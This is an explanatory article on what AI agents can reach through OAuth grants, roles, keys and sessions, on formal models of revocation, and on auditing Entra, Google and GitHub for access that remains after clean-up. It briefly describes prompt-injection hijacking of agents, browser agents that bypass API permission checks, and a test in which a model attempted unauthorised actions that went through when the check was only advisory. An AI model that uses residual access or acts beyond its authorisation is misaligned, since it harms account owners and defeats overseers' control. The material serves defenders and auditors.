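# What an AI agent can access through OAuth grants, roles, sessions and tokens, and how to check what remains after clean-up

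## How an AI agent gets authority over other people's accounts

An AI agent is a program that uses a language model to choose actions and carries them out through other software, for example by sending email, editing files or changing code. To act in somebody's account, it needs permission that the service will accept. Agents get much of that permission through OAuth 2.0, the standard behind the "connect your account" buttons on many websites. They also get it through fixed keys, administrator roles and browsers that a person has left signed in. Each service keeps its own records of these permissions, and no single screen shows them all, so it is hard to work out what an agent can do and even harder to be sure that it has lost access.

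For example, an employee can connect an AI assistant to her work email and files, which her company keeps with Google, and to a code repository on GitHub. This takes a few minutes and a few clicks.

Before OAuth, an account owner would have had to give an AI assistant their passwords. *The OAuth 2.0 Authorization Framework* (Hardt, 2012), the text of the standard, lists the problems with sharing passwords this way. The outside company had to store the password and could access everything it opened. The owner could cut off one company only by changing the password, which also cut off every other company using it. OAuth instead gives the outside company its own credential.

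### The exchange, step by step

The standard has four parties. The employee is the user (formally the "resource owner"). The assistant is the client. The authorization server is the system that checks who she is, asks for her consent and issues credentials. The resource server is the service that holds the data, here the mail, file or code service. Google and GitHub document much the same sequence:

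1. The assistant sends her browser to the authorization server, along with the assistant's own identifier and a list of scopes. A scope is a named permission, such as reading mail.
2. The authorization server checks who she is and shows a consent page with the permissions on it. She agrees, and the service now holds a grant: a stored record that she has allowed this application these permissions.
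3. Her browser returns to the assistant carrying a temporary code. GitHub's code expires after ten minutes.
4. The assistant's server sends the code back to the authorization server together with a secret that proves which application it is. In return it gets an access token and, where it needs lasting access, a refresh token. It never sees her password.
5. The assistant attaches the access token to each request it makes. The resource server checks the token and, if it is valid, hands over the mail or the file.
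6. When the access token expires, the assistant presents the refresh token to the authorization server and gets a new one. The employee need not be at her desk, or even awake.

The refresh token goes only to the authorization server, not to the resource server, which holds the data. The two servers may be one system or two, and Hardt's standard doesn't define how they communicate. Some access tokens are references that the resource server looks up. Others contain their permissions and are signed, so the resource server can accept them without contacting the authorization server.

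One grant can produce many tokens. GitHub allows an application ten tokens for each combination of user and scopes, and Google allows 100 refresh tokens for each account and client. The consent page does not always show what a token will allow. Suppose the employee authorised the assistant on GitHub for her profile one day and for her repositories on another. If the assistant later sends her through authorisation without naming a scope, GitHub skips the list of permissions and issues a token that covers both.

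Scopes can also grant more access than the job needs. An older-style OAuth app on GitHub that needs to read issues (the to-do items attached to a project) has to request the `repo` scope, which also gives it access to the code. On Microsoft's platform, any permission to act for a user implicitly comes with permission to keep that access after the user has left. The consent page lists this as "Maintain access to data you have given it access to", which is easy to overlook.

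How long credentials last depends on the provider. Microsoft gives most refresh tokens 90 days by default. Each use produces a new token without cancelling the old one, so an assistant in regular use can keep renewing its access. A traditional GitHub OAuth token has no expiry date. Developers can now choose tokens that expire after eight hours, with a refresh token that lapses after six months without use, but tokens GitHub issued before a developer made that change remain long-lived.

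### Routes without a consent page

A session is a signed-in state that a service remembers, usually through a browser cookie. Some agents operate a browser by clicking and typing as a person would, and can work inside the employee's session. *Identity Management for Agentic AI* (South, 2025), a paper for the OpenID Foundation, which develops sign-in standards, gives OpenAI's Operator as an example. Such agents bypass the permission checks that services build into their APIs, so OAuth scopes don't limit what they can reach. A service can also hardly tell their actions from the user's.

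An API key is a fixed secret that gives a program access until someone deletes or replaces it. *AI Identity* (Otsuka, Toyoda and Leung, 2026), a review of the standards in this area, cites an industry survey in which 45.6% of organisations ran agents on shared API keys and only 21.9% treated an agent as an identity in its own right. If several agents share a key, the key alone cannot show which of them made a call, and deleting it cuts off that access for all of them.

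Applications can have accounts too. In Microsoft Entra, Microsoft's directory product, an application's account within an organisation is called a service principal. Google's equivalent is the service account, which signs in with its own cryptographic key and needs no user's consent. An administrator can give such an account a role assignment, a record that grants it a set of rights over all or part of a system.

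Roles are easy to miss because they are recorded separately from consent, so a list of consents does not show everything an application can do. Microsoft warns administrators that an application can also gain access through four other systems: Entra's built-in roles, the role systems of its Azure cloud and its Exchange mail service, and a separate consent system in Teams. Microsoft also notes that an application may need both a Graph permission and a role to access some data in Graph, the interface through which programs reach Microsoft's cloud services.

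### Whose rights, and whose name

A delegated permission lets an application act as a signed-in user, within the limits of what that user may do. An application permission belongs to the application itself and involves no user. Two permissions with the same name can therefore give very different access. In Microsoft's example, `Files.Read.All` lets an application read only the files the signed-in user can open when it is granted as a delegated permission, but any file in the organisation when it is granted as an application permission.

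Users can consent to many delegated permissions themselves, while application permissions generally need an administrator's consent. Microsoft's directory records delegated permissions as an `OAuth2PermissionGrant` and application permissions as an `appRoleAssignment`, so anyone who checks only one kind of record will miss the other.

GitHub has a similar split between OAuth apps and GitHub Apps. An OAuth app acts as the user who authorised it and loses access to a repository when she does. A GitHub App, the newer kind, can also act as itself under a bot's name, with tokens that last an hour. This is tidier in most respects, and GitHub recommends it. But a GitHub App stays installed if the person who set it up leaves the organisation, so closing her account ends the OAuth app's access but not the GitHub App's.

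There is a separate matter of whose name goes on the action. Jones, Nadalin and colleagues, in *OAuth 2.0 Token Exchange*, an extension to the standard, distinguish two arrangements. Under impersonation, the agent receives a token that identifies the employee, and the service that receives it is to all appearances dealing with her. Under delegation, the agent keeps its own identity, and the token shows that it is acting on behalf of the employee. The contents of a delegation token for her assistant might look like this:

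```
{
  "iss": "https://login.example.com",
  "aud": "https://files.example.com",
  "exp": 1796472000,
  "scope": "files.read",
  "sub": "employee@example.com",
  "act": { "sub": "assistant@agents.example.com" }
}
```

Each line is a "claim". The first three give the issuer, the service that should accept the token, and the token's expiry time in seconds since 1970. The `scope` claim gives the permission, `sub` (subject) identifies the employee, and `act` (actor) identifies the agent. Without `act`, this would be an impersonation token. The file service would still provide the file, but it could log only the employee's name.

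South reports that services often log an agent's calls in a way that makes them indistinguishable from the user's own, and wants "on behalf of" tokens to replace impersonation. The components exist, but vendors have not agreed on how to combine them. *OAuth Actor Profile for Delegation* (McGuinness, 2026), a draft proposal from April, notes that existing specifications do not define a consistent way to represent delegation relationships across token types. An `act` claim is therefore useful to an investigator when present, but investigators should not count on finding one.

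### What changes when the client is an agent

South points out that an agent is an OAuth client like any other, and all six steps of the exchange apply to it unchanged. South thinks the existing framework works well when the user is present and the agent stays inside one organisation's systems. Otsuka and colleagues are more pessimistic and describe infrastructure that has collapsed. South's account seems more accurate for the employee's assistant, at least until she asks it to work overnight across Google and GitHub. She is then no longer present, and the work spans more than one organisation's systems.

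OAuth assumes that a person consents and the client then does the job promptly. Agent tasks can run for hours or days without a fresh sign-in, as Otsuka and colleagues observe, and a token may stay valid long after the reasons for issuing it have gone. Long tasks outlast access tokens, which encourages developers to use refresh tokens and other long-lived credentials, the ones that matter most at clean-up.

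An agent also chooses its own actions. When someone presses "save to calendar" in an ordinary app, the click is fairly good evidence of what they wanted. An agent has to infer what they want from a sentence, a scanned invoice or a forwarded email thread. An ordinary app with too many permissions will probably never use most of them, because nobody wrote code that does. An agent might use any of them, for example because somebody planted instructions in a document it read. Otsuka and colleagues stress that the credentials remain valid throughout such a hijacking. An agent's permissions are therefore a better guide to its authority than its intended job.

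An agent can also call other agents. The assistant might pass a coding task to a specialist agent, which passes the testing to a third. Each step should narrow the permissions, but Otsuka and colleagues found no production-ready standard that lets every service along such a chain trace the authority back to the person who gave it. Token exchange partly addresses this by nesting one `act` claim inside another to record earlier agents. But those earlier agents are recorded only as history, and a service deciding on access is allowed to consider only the current actor and the token's top-level claims, such as the user and the scope.

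More important for clean-up, the exchange does not tie the new token closely to the old one. Jones and colleagues say that a system may pass on notice that the old token has been revoked, but that the protocol does not generally do this. The specialist agent's token can therefore keep working after someone revokes the assistant's.

An agent often does not hold its own credentials. Many agents reach other services through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a common standard for linking language models to tools. The agent signs in to an MCP server, which then has to sign in to the service itself, such as GitHub or email. South notes that MCP has not fully standardised this second sign-in, so developers often build their own. Otsuka and colleagues write that an agent signed in to an MCP server can use every tool there without a separate check for each, and can end up with far more permission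 than anyone meant to give it.

A connector service is a company that stores users' tokens and keys so that agents can call other services through it. Otsuka and colleagues describe this design as a token vault. The agent holds only a handle that refers to the stored credential, and the vault either makes the call itself or returns a short-lived token for that one call. Otsuka and colleagues argue that someone who steals what the agent holds gets nothing usable, and that cancelling the handle is enough to revoke access.

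The first half of that is a real benefit, but the second half is true only of the agent's link to the vault. Cancelling the handle does not by itself cancel the refresh token that the vault holds for the employee's mail, and a thief who breaks into the vault can use that token without a handle. The incident reports include a breach at Composio, a connector service. If the connector is the application registered with Google, the employee's Google account will list the connector instead of the assistant, and she may not recognise the connector's name when she cleans up.

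### Effective authority and residual access

An access path is one chain of grants, roles and credentials by which an agent can reach a resource. Effective authority is everything an agent can do through all its access paths. For the employee's assistant, these paths include the Google and GitHub grants, any role an administrator gave its service principal, any API key someone pasted into its settings, any browser session it can use, and any access a connector or another agent holds for it. Residual access is access that still works after someone has tried to remove it.

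If the employee becomes uneasy about the assistant and changes her password, the assistant may keep its access. Before OAuth, the change would have ended it. OAuth deliberately gives the outside company a credential separate from her password, so each provider decides whether a password change revokes that credential. When a user changes her own password, Microsoft does not revoke the refresh tokens it issued to applications that can keep a secret on a server, as a hosted assistant normally can.

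Google is stricter about mail. According to Google's *Automatic OAuth 2.0 token revocation upon password change*, changing a Google password cancels both access and refresh tokens for applications that use mail scopes. Applications built on Apps Script, Google's own scripting tool, keep their tokens even if they read mail. The employee's assistant would probably lose access to her mail. The notice does not guarantee that a token covering only her files would be cancelled, and changing her Google password does not affect the token that GitHub issued.

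She might press "disconnect" instead, but that button changes only one record in one place. In the assistant's own settings, it may delete the assistant's copy of a token without cancelling the grant at Google, depending on how the developer built it. In her Google account, it doesn't affect the assistant's access to GitHub. Even within one service, some things can outlast the token. An OAuth app on GitHub can set up webhooks, which are automatic messages that GitHub sends to an outside address whenever something happens in a repository. If someone deletes the app's token, the assistant can no longer request data, but the webhooks keep sending updates until a user removes them by hand, because GitHub can't clear them automatically.

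South also distinguishes revoking an agent's credentials from de-provisioning it, which means removing its identity and everything attached to that identity. An agent that has only had its credentials revoked may keep its registration and its trust relationships with other systems, and could use them again if someone issued it a new token. The effect of each kind of revocation varies by product. Checking for remaining access requires a full list of the access paths that existed before the clean-up. If nobody knew that the assistant's service principal had a role, nobody will have removed it, and a check of only the employee's three connections will miss it.

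## Formal models of delegation and revocation

An agent can combine access paths, so a list of the paths does not by itself show what the agent can do. Researchers modelled such combinations for databases decades ago, and several groups adapted the models to AI agents in 2026. During clean-up, the models help determine which access disappears when someone removes a grant, and when it is safe to conclude that nothing more will happen.

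### Adding up access paths

Along a single path, every link has to allow an action before the agent can take it. Take a path p that runs from the employee through one or more agents to a service. Let S₁ to Sₙ be the actions that the scopes at each step allow, U the actions that the employee herself may take, and P the actions that the service's own policy permits. The authority along the path is the intersection of these sets, meaning the actions that appear in all of them:

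```
A(p) = S₁ ∩ S₂ ∩ … ∩ Sₙ ∩ U ∩ P
```

*Overlaying Governance* (Ibrahim and Li, 2026) gives the reasoning behind these terms. Scopes are usually a subset of what the user can do, and they should narrow each time one agent delegates to another. The service that holds the data still applies its own rules to decide whether to allow access. For an application permission, the formula omits U.

The formula holds only if every term is enforced. If the assistant hands a job to a specialist agent that uses its own, broader credential, the job runs with the specialist's authority. That credential is best treated as a separate path with its own intersection.

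An agent with several paths can use whichever one works. Its effective authority E is therefore the union, meaning every action that at least one path allows:

```
E = A(p₁) ∪ A(p₂) ∪ … ∪ A(pₘ)
```

Suppose the employee's assistant can reach a company budget file in three ways:

| Path | What the grant, role or key allows | Other limits | Authority along the path |
|---|---|---|---|
| The employee's grant to the assistant | read, edit | She may read and edit; company policy lets apps acting for users only read | read |
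| A role on the assistant's service principal | read, edit | None | read, edit |
| A key that a connector service holds | read | None | read |

Here E is {read, edit}. If the employee disconnects the assistant, the first path disappears but E stays the same. Deleting the connector's key as well doesn't change E either. Removing only the role would end editing but not reading. The assistant loses access to the file only when all three paths are gone. Until then, each removal can succeed without changing what the assistant can open.

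The union rule assumes that each path is enough on its own to allow an action. Where Microsoft requires both a permission and a role, the two records form one path, and an administrator can close it by removing either. The rule also covers only single actions, not sequences of them. An agent that can read the budget through one path and send email through another can email the budget to a stranger, even if neither path alone would allow it.

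### Delegation as a graph

When agents delegate to other agents, drawing a graph is easier than listing paths. Each person or agent is a point, and each grant is an arrow from the giver to the receiver. Authority starts with the resource's owner, so anyone who can be reached from the owner by following the arrows has access. Each graph covers one permission, so reading and editing need separate graphs.

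In 2001 Hagström, Jajodia and colleagues classified the meanings of "revoke" in such a graph, based on what database systems already did. *Modelling Delegation and Revocation Schemes in IDP* (Cramer, Van Hertum and colleagues, 2014) restates the classification with formal definitions. The classification has three dimensions (propagation, dominance and resilience) with two options each, giving eight schemes.

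A small example shows the differences. An administrator owns some files and grants access to the assistant and to a scheduling agent, both of which may pass it on. The scheduling agent also grants access to the assistant, and the assistant grants access to a testing agent.

```
administrator ──> assistant ──> testing agent
administrator ──> scheduling agent ──> assistant
```

The administrator now revokes her own grant to the assistant.

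Propagation is whether a revocation also affects agents further down the chain, such as the testing agent. A local revocation affects only the assistant. If the assistant loses its right to delegate, the system reissues the grants it made in the administrator's name, so the testing agent keeps its access. A global revocation deletes those grants and all the grants further down the chain that depended on them. Cramer and colleagues explain that when an employee moves to another post, the people she gave access to should usually keep it, which calls for a local revocation. If she has abused her rights, they should probably lose it, which calls for a global one.

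Dominance determines whether a revocation can also remove grants made by other grantors, in this example the scheduling agent. A weak revocation leaves those grants in place. No agent loses access here, because the assistant still has access through the scheduling agent and the testing agent still has access through the assistant. A strong revocation also removes the scheduling agent's grant to the assistant, because the scheduling agent's authority depends on the administrator.

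Strong revocation cannot remove permissions granted by someone whose authority is independent of the person revoking. If the employee strongly revokes the assistant's access, the assistant keeps any role that an administrator gave it. The employee has no power over that role and may not know that it exists.

Resilience describes whether a revocation deletes a grant or only blocks it. A block, or "negative authorisation", leaves the original grant on file so that someone can restore it later. Hagström and colleagues left open whether a block should override grants from other people. Cramer and colleagues assume that it does not, so an administrator's block suspends her own grant to the assistant but leaves the scheduling agent's grant active. A product could follow either rule, so an investigator who finds an agent marked "blocked" needs to know which rule applies.

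For an agent that someone has hijacked, the strong global delete is usually the closest match to what a defender wants.

### Removing one grant and keeping the rest

Often nobody has been hijacked and an organisation only wants to withdraw one delegation without breaking unrelated work. Liu, Yu and Jiang (2026), in *VERA*, define exactly who should lose access in that case. Let G be the graph, R the set of grants to remove, and reach(G) everyone with an unbroken chain from a source of authority. Then the set that should lose access is:

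```
T(R, G) = reach(G) \ reach(G \ R)
```

The backslash means "leaving out", so the agents to revoke are all those that have access now, leaving out those that would still have it without the removed grants. An agent is revoked only if every one of its chains used a removed grant. This amounts to the weak global delete. Computing it takes about two milliseconds for a graph of 2,000 agents.

Liu and colleagues compare the formula with two common shortcuts. The first revokes the agent that held the grant and everything below it, as if the graph were a tree, so it cuts off agents that have another valid source. The second follows the chain only through one organisation's own records, so it misses agents that another organisation runs.

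They tested the shortcuts by running 25 small workflows in LangGraph, a framework for building multi-agent programs, and replaying 1,960 withdrawals of a single grant. The tree shortcut gave the right answer in 35.7% of withdrawals. It wrongly cut off the agent in all 320 withdrawals where the agent had another source of authority. The one-organisation shortcut was right in 49.0% of withdrawals. It missed at least one party that should have lost access in all 880 withdrawals where the loss should have extended to another organisation.

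VERA's formula scored perfectly because it also defined the right answers, so only the shortcuts' errors are informative. Liu and colleagues also designed the workflows, so the percentages don't show how often the errors happen in practice. The conditions for these errors may be common, since 31 of 47 graphs they extracted from other developers' LangGraph applications contained an agent with more than one grantor.

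Their most useful result for clean-up concerns removing several grants together. If agents A and B have each delegated to C, removing either grant alone leaves C authorised, but removing both cuts C off. A program that works out each removal separately and adds up the results will wrongly report that no agent loses access. Liu and colleagues tried 39,991 random sets of two to four removals, and this method missed at least one agent that lost access in about 21% of them. Someone cleaning up after an incident removes grants in batches, so this mistake would tend to appear when it does most harm.

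VERA assumes that any one source of authority is enough, and it does not account for the time a revocation takes to reach every service. It also depends on each organisation signing honest and complete records of the delegations it has accepted. Because it deliberately preserves access that has an independent source, it is unsuitable for an agent that nobody trusts any more. Liu and colleagues accept that coarser methods, such as revoking everything an agent holds, suit cases like a stolen key.

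### Why current access is not enough to go on

VERA's formula needs the grants themselves, because a table of who has access today does not contain enough information to predict what a revocation will do. *ResidualAuth* (Choi, Jeong and colleagues, 2026) proves that such a table is insufficient, then tests whether language models can keep track of the missing information.

In a basic example, an organisation authorises Agent 1, which authorises Agent 2 to export some data. In a second version, the organisation also authorises Agent 2 directly. Both agents have access in both versions, so their current permissions look the same. If the organisation then revokes its grant to Agent 1, Agent 2 should still be able to export the data only if it has the direct grant.

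The number of such hidden differences grows very fast with the number of parties. Choi and colleagues put the owner and N other parties in a chain, each authorising the next, then add optional direct grants that skip links. There are N(N−1)/2 possible skips. None changes who can reach whom, but each can affect the outcome of some later revocation. With ten parties below the owner, there are 45 possible skips, so 2⁴⁵ (about 35 trillion) different sets of grants produce the same access table.

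When a person or agent loses access, some systems keep the grants they made but make them dormant. These grants start working again if the person or agent regains access. An administrator who restores the assistant's access months after a clean-up could unintentionally revive its grant to the testing agent.

The tests measure whether a model can tell if an agent may still act after a revocation. Choi and colleagues wrote the episodes in pairs. The two episodes in a pair have the same current permissions, upcoming revocation and final question, but different past grants and opposite correct answers. A model gets credit only if it answers both correctly, so one that always answers "deny" scores zero.

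The researchers first gave four open-weight models an extract of the event history, capped at 256 tokens (fragments of text here, not credentials). Three models solved none of the 16 pairs and one solved two. When the researchers also gave them a trusted decision on the question, three solved all 16 and one solved 15. This is mostly a check that the models could use an answer when they had one. The test of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 is a better test of reasoning because the model received no answer. It solved 30 of 32 pairs from the full history. It solved none from the extracts, which were impossible to solve because they were identical for the two halves of each pair.

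In a harder test, Qwen3.6 and Gemma 4 had to keep their own notes. They read events in batches of eight and could keep at most 1,024 tokens of notes after each batch, which was always enough for a complete record of the grants. Qwen solved 57 of 96 pairs from its own notes and 94 from the exact record, while Gemma solved 61 and 88.

Choi and colleagues then ran the saved notes through an ordinary program to test whether errors came from bad notes or from misuse of good ones, and found both. When earlier revocations had cascaded down a chain, Gemma's notes failed the program's checks for every pair, for example because they included a grant but omitted the parent grant that supported it. When grants had expired, Gemma's notes passed for 30 of 32 pairs, but Gemma answered only half of those 30 correctly.

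This evidence comes from synthetic episodes and only a few models. A better model would presumably keep better notes, though no model can recover a distinction that was left out of its notes. It still seems safe to conclude that a separate system should hold the grant records and enforce the decision. In one comparison, Qwen attempted eight unauthorised actions in each of two sets of 128 episodes. When the authorisation check was only advisory, all eight went through. When a gate blocked any action the records did not support, none went through, although Qwen's judgement had not improved.

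### When authorised work outlives the authority

Graphs of grants show who may start something new, but they show little about work that an agent has already started. The survey *Rethinking Access Control for AI Agents* (Zhou and Zhang, 2026) lists several ways such work can continue. A delegated agent can carry on after its parent agent changes plan, a saved result can remain after access to its source is lost, and a retry can repeat an operation whose outcome is unknown.

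Zhu and Wang (2026) build *Authorization Revocation for Long-Running AI Agents* around a counterexample to the usual idea of shutting an agent down. Two independent sources of authority, A and B, which they call roots, support a remote worker, a program that carries out jobs for others. An agent working under A places a message in a durable queue and makes a reservation with a provider. The reservation could be a held hotel room, for example, which the message will turn into a paid booking. When somebody then shuts the agent down, the cancellation request succeeds, the authorization server revokes the agent's token, and the agent's process exits.

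All three reports are accurate, but the booking still happens. The queue accepted the message before the shutdown began, so the worker picks it up and completes the reservation. Cancelling the task changed its status, revoking access ended one token that the queued job may no longer need, and the shutdown ended one process on one machine.

Deleting the worker would stop the booking but would also stop legitimate work under B. Leaving the worker alone would let A's leftover job run under B's authority. Zhu and Wang's procedure is meant to avoid both errors. Its goal, which they call "root-scoped quiescence", is a state in which one chosen root can no longer cause any new effect, whatever other roots are doing. The procedure works as follows.

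1. A central ledger makes the cut. It numbers each root's periods of authority, and in one transaction it retires the current period for A. In the same transaction it freezes a list of every service and channel that A's work could reach, and a list of the messages already sent under A. From then on nobody can issue or pass on authority under the retired period. Jobs that already have it can still use it for the moment.
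2. The system finds the jobs that depend on A. Each job has a record of the combinations of roots that could authorise it and of the one it is actually using. A job that runs on A but could run on B alone may continue if it gets a fresh authorisation under B, for exactly the same remaining work. A job that needs A and B together cannot switch in this way.
3. Each service puts up a fence. After that point the service refuses any action that relies on the retired period. For each relevant action that it accepted before the fence, it issues a receipt. Only the order of events at that service matters, so services don't need to agree on the time.
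4. The system accounts for messages in transit. Each message has a unique identifier, one record of its sending and one record of its end. It can end by entering a job on a covered service, by meeting a fence, or by expiring under an enforced deadline. The records of sending and ending must both match the frozen list exactly.
5. A verifier examines the evidence and returns one of three outcomes. "Quiescent" means closed: A can cause nothing new. "Not quiescent" means that the verifier has found something still live. "Indeterminate" means that it cannot tell.

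An old job can still succeed in the gap between the cut and the fences, and the receipts record what happened in that gap. A fence also has to check authority when an action takes effect, not when the agent prepared it. *Temporary Authority, Permanent Effects* (Santos-Grueiro, 2026) studies that moment, because an agent can commit a lasting change using an approval that is no longer valid. *Lingering Authority* (Santos-Grueiro, 2026) covers the simpler case of a coding agent that tries to reuse a temporary permission after it has closed, which the monitor refuses. But a call that the monitor allowed before closure and that is still running must either finish first or be checked again, as Zhu and Wang note.

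The message accounting is needed because two services' reports can suggest that no work remains when a job is still live. One service sends a message and then reports that it has no work left. The other reports an empty inbox just before the message arrives. Both reports are correct when made, but neither includes the job in the message still in transit.

The verifier needs an "indeterminate" verdict because it sometimes cannot tell whether any jobs are pending. Suppose a service offers no way to list or block pending jobs. It might have nothing pending, or it might have one delayed job that will run tomorrow, and the two cases look identical from outside. Zhu and Wang prove that no verifier can always be right about both. In their scheme, therefore, neither a timeout nor an agent's own assurance that it has stopped counts as a pass. If the verifier has firm evidence of one live job, it returns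 "not quiescent" even when other evidence is missing.

A "quiescent" result does not undo anything that took effect before the fences were set up, and some processes may still be running.

### What the tests and proofs establish

Zhu and Wang tested a working version on 17 cases, and all 17 came out as they expected. In the most informative cases, a worker has already scheduled an action before anyone intervenes. These cases are good evidence that the fence is what blocks the late action. Cancellation alone let the action through in both cases where it was tried. A cut without a fence also let it through. A cut with a fence blocked it in both cases, and the block held after a restart and against a process using an out-of-date copy of the ledger.

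They also wrote a separate program to check the records of each run, and it agreed on all 17 runs. They then altered records in 44 ways, for instance by moving the sending of a message to after the cut, and recalculated the checksums so the records looked intact. The checker rejected all 44.

The whole exercise ran locally, without network requests or outside providers. Zhu and Wang chose the cases and the expected outcomes themselves, so the perfect scores show that the program follows its design. They are not evidence about Google, GitHub or any other real service, and Zhu and Wang do not claim they are.

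The proofs go further than the tests but depend on a list of assumptions. One that is especially hard to meet is that the frozen list includes every route by which A's work could have an effect. If a listed service reveals nothing, the outcome is "indeterminate", which is safe. But the verifier does not check services missing from the list, so it can return "quiescent" while a missing route still works. The assistant's forgotten service principal is one such route. Zhu and Wang's theorem does not cover missing routes, which they leave to an audit of the list.

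A technical note by Moon Lee of the RISU Institute, *From Revocation to Closure* (2026), has a related idea of proof. Zhu and Wang describe it as a way to organise evidence that an agent is finished, under four headings: authority, execution, commitments and operational state. A verifier then compares the evidence with a specification declared in advance. Zhu and Wang regard this as complementary to their own procedure, which performs the shutdown and produces such evidence. Both approaches treat proof of removal as something a third party can check, which is a much higher standard than a success message. Both also rely on what somebody declared at the start, whether a specification or a list of routes, so any gap in it carries over into the proof.

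### Whether real services fit the models

Testing is needed to show that a real service behaves as a model requires. *When Does Authorization End?* (Santos-Grueiro, 2026) examines six routes from permission to effect in four systems: GitHub, Kubernetes (which runs and manages software across many machines), and the messaging systems NATS and Kafka. It distinguishes two meanings of "revoked". Future use is closed when nobody can obtain new permission under a grant. Effects are closed when permission already issued can no longer lead to an outcome that the application would reject.

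In Kafka, a write request that has already been authorised can finish after its permission is deleted. Kafka's servers, called brokers, each check whether a program may write data. Santos-Grueiro paused a write request after a broker had authorised it, deleted the permission, and waited until every broker had applied the deletion. The deletion blocked future use of the permission, but the paused request still wrote its data when it resumed.

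Santos-Grueiro's first model of Kafka treated the shutdown as complete once every broker had applied the change. The reasoning was sound, but the model stopped one step before the data is written. A proof does not reveal this kind of error because it covers only the steps included in the model.

In NATS, a program that had already received a message could still publish results from it when the count of stored and waiting messages was zero, so an administrator who checked only the queue would have missed this program. An agent that merges code through GitHub's MCP server cannot require that the code is still the version someone reviewed, although GitHub's ordinary interface offers that check. In a controlled run, the tool merged a version other than the reviewed one.

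Such gaps can be fixed. For Kafka, Santos-Grueiro built a gate that blocks new use of a revoked permission and reports the revocation complete only after earlier requests have finished. In a test deployment, it closed the gap for one kind of write without delaying unrelated requests. Santos-Grueiro chose the six routes for variety, not to estimate how common these failures are. None of the routes involves a mail or file service like the ones the employee connected.

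## Working out an agent's authority from configuration records

An agent's effective authority is the union of its access paths, so working it out starts with a list of those paths. Most paths leave a record somewhere: in an organisation's directory, at the service that holds the data, or in the agent's own settings. Each company uses its own names for these records, so it helps to go through them in a fixed order:

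1. List every identity that the agent uses.
2. List the grants that let each identity act for a user.
3. List the permissions that each identity holds in its own right.
4. List its roles, including any that it gets through groups.
5. List the other accounts and applications that it owns or controls.
6. List the credentials that can sign in as each identity.
7. Search the agent's own settings for connector accounts, tool servers and keys.
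8. List whatever the agent has created or obtained, and repeat the steps for each new identity.

The table shows where to look in Entra, Google and GitHub. The Entra names in code type come from Microsoft Graph. The Google and GitHub entries are the nearest equivalents and don't always match exactly.

| To list | Microsoft Entra | Google Workspace | GitHub |
|---|---|---|---|
| Identities | Service principals, agent identities, agent users | OAuth clients, service accounts | OAuth apps, GitHub Apps, user accounts |
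| Grants from users | `oAuth2PermissionGrant` | Each user's `tokens` list | Each user's list of authorised apps |
| The application's own permissions | `appRoleAssignment` | Domain-wide delegation | GitHub App installations |
| Roles and groups | `unifiedRoleAssignment`, `transitiveMemberOf`, and Azure's separate role assignments | Administrator roles, groups, and Google Cloud's separate roles | Organisation roles, teams, repository permissions |
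| Ownership | `ownedObjects` | Google Cloud roles over service accounts | Owners of organisations, repositories and apps |
| Credentials | `passwordCredentials`, `keyCredentials`, `federatedIdentityCredentials` | Service account keys | Personal access tokens, SSH keys, deploy keys |
| Things the agent created | Audit log, `createdByAppId` | Audit logs | Audit log, webhooks, keys |

### Identities, grants and permissions

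One agent can have several identities. The employee's assistant might be a service principal in Entra and an OAuth client at Google, while GitHub lists only the connector service that holds its token. Searching for the assistant's product name could therefore miss some of these identities.

Entra also filters its list of applications by default. Virtualization Review's *The Threat Lurking in Your Entra Directory* (2025) describes an organisation whose list grew from 68 entries to 712 when the filter was removed. Most of the extra entries are Microsoft's own and need little attention. But the default list also leaves out managed identities, which are accounts that Azure creates and maintains, and an agent that runs on an Azure machine may sign in through one.

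An ordinary application has two records in Entra. Its registration, in the developer's organisation, lists the permissions the developer wants. Its service principal, in each organisation that uses the application, has the permissions that somebody granted. *Auditing Application Permissions in Microsoft Entra ID*, a guide by the French security company Quarkslab, warns that people often confuse the two. An investigator needs the service principal to calculate the application's effective authority.

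A record of delegated permissions looks like this:

```
{
  "clientId": "(the assistant's service principal)",
  "consentType": "AllPrincipals",
  "principalId": null,
  "resourceId": "(Microsoft Graph)",
  "scope": "User.Read Files.Read.All"
}
```

`AllPrincipals` means an administrator consented for everyone, so the assistant can read files for any user who signs in to it. If one employee had consented for herself, the value would be `Principal` and the next line would identify her. According to Microsoft's *List a user's oauth2PermissionGrants*, a search for one user's grants leaves out grants that cover all users, which makes them easy to miss. Searching by application finds both kinds.

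Application permissions have a different record, which identifies each permission by a long code that the investigator has to look up. Microsoft's example of this record includes a creation date, but the delegated record has no date field, so an investigator needs a log to date an employee's consent. Microsoft cautions that both lists can lag behind recent changes, so an investigator should repeat any query made just after somebody added or removed a permission.

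Google Workspace lists third-party grants one user at a time. According to Google's *REST Resource* page for tokens, each entry includes the application's identifier and name, its scopes and the user. Finding every user who has connected an assistant means repeating the query for every account.

Google's nearest equivalent to an application permission is domain-wide delegation. According to Google's *Control API access with domain-wide delegation*, it lets an application access all users' data, within the scopes an administrator chose, without asking those users for consent. An investigator who checks only users' grants could therefore miss an application that can read the whole company's mail. A top-level administrator can find domain-wide delegations on a separate page of the Admin console.

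On GitHub, users create personal access tokens by hand and paste them into other programs. An organisation's owners can check a page that lists the newer "fine-grained" tokens but not the older "classic" ones, as GitHub's *Reviewing and revoking personal access tokens in your organization* explains. Classic tokens can still access the organisation's resources unless it has restricted them. An owner who suspects that an agent has a classic token has to ask the employee who might have created it, or look where the agent stores its credentials.

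### Roles, groups and ownership

An agent may get the same role by more than one route. Microsoft gives the example of Alice, who is a User Administrator both directly and through a group. If someone removes her direct assignment, she still has the role through the group.

The Graph query `transitiveRoleAssignments` returns all three of Alice's assignments, along with the group that gives her each indirect one. The query is still in beta and covers only Entra's directory roles. To find a role over Azure storage or virtual machines, an investigator can use Microsoft's *List servicePrincipal transitive memberOf* to get the agent's groups, including groups within groups, and then look up each group's Azure roles.

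Microsoft documents a page in the Entra portal that shows whether each of a user's roles was assigned directly or through a group. Quarkslab's report that the portal does not show roles an identity gets through a group is therefore probably too broad. Quarkslab also found no single view of all role assignments across all identities.

Some administrators activate a role only when they need it, and for a limited time. An agent with delegated permissions works within the user's rights, so an administrator's agent may gain authority while the role is active. A list of the agent's access made before activation would omit this increase.

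For this calculation, an agent has all the authority of any identity it controls, so ownership can matter more than the agent's own roles. In Entra, the owner of an application's registration can add a credential to it and then sign in as that application. Quarkslab describes a user with no privileged role who owns an application with the Global Administrator role, the most powerful in the directory. A check of the user's own account finds nothing unusual, but the user can do everything a Global Administrator can. The same applies to an agent that owns a registration.

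Trust between identities can have the same effect. A federated credential is a setting that lets one identity sign in as another without a secret. If an application trusts a virtual machine's managed identity, an agent running on that machine can get tokens as the application, even though the machine holds no key for it.

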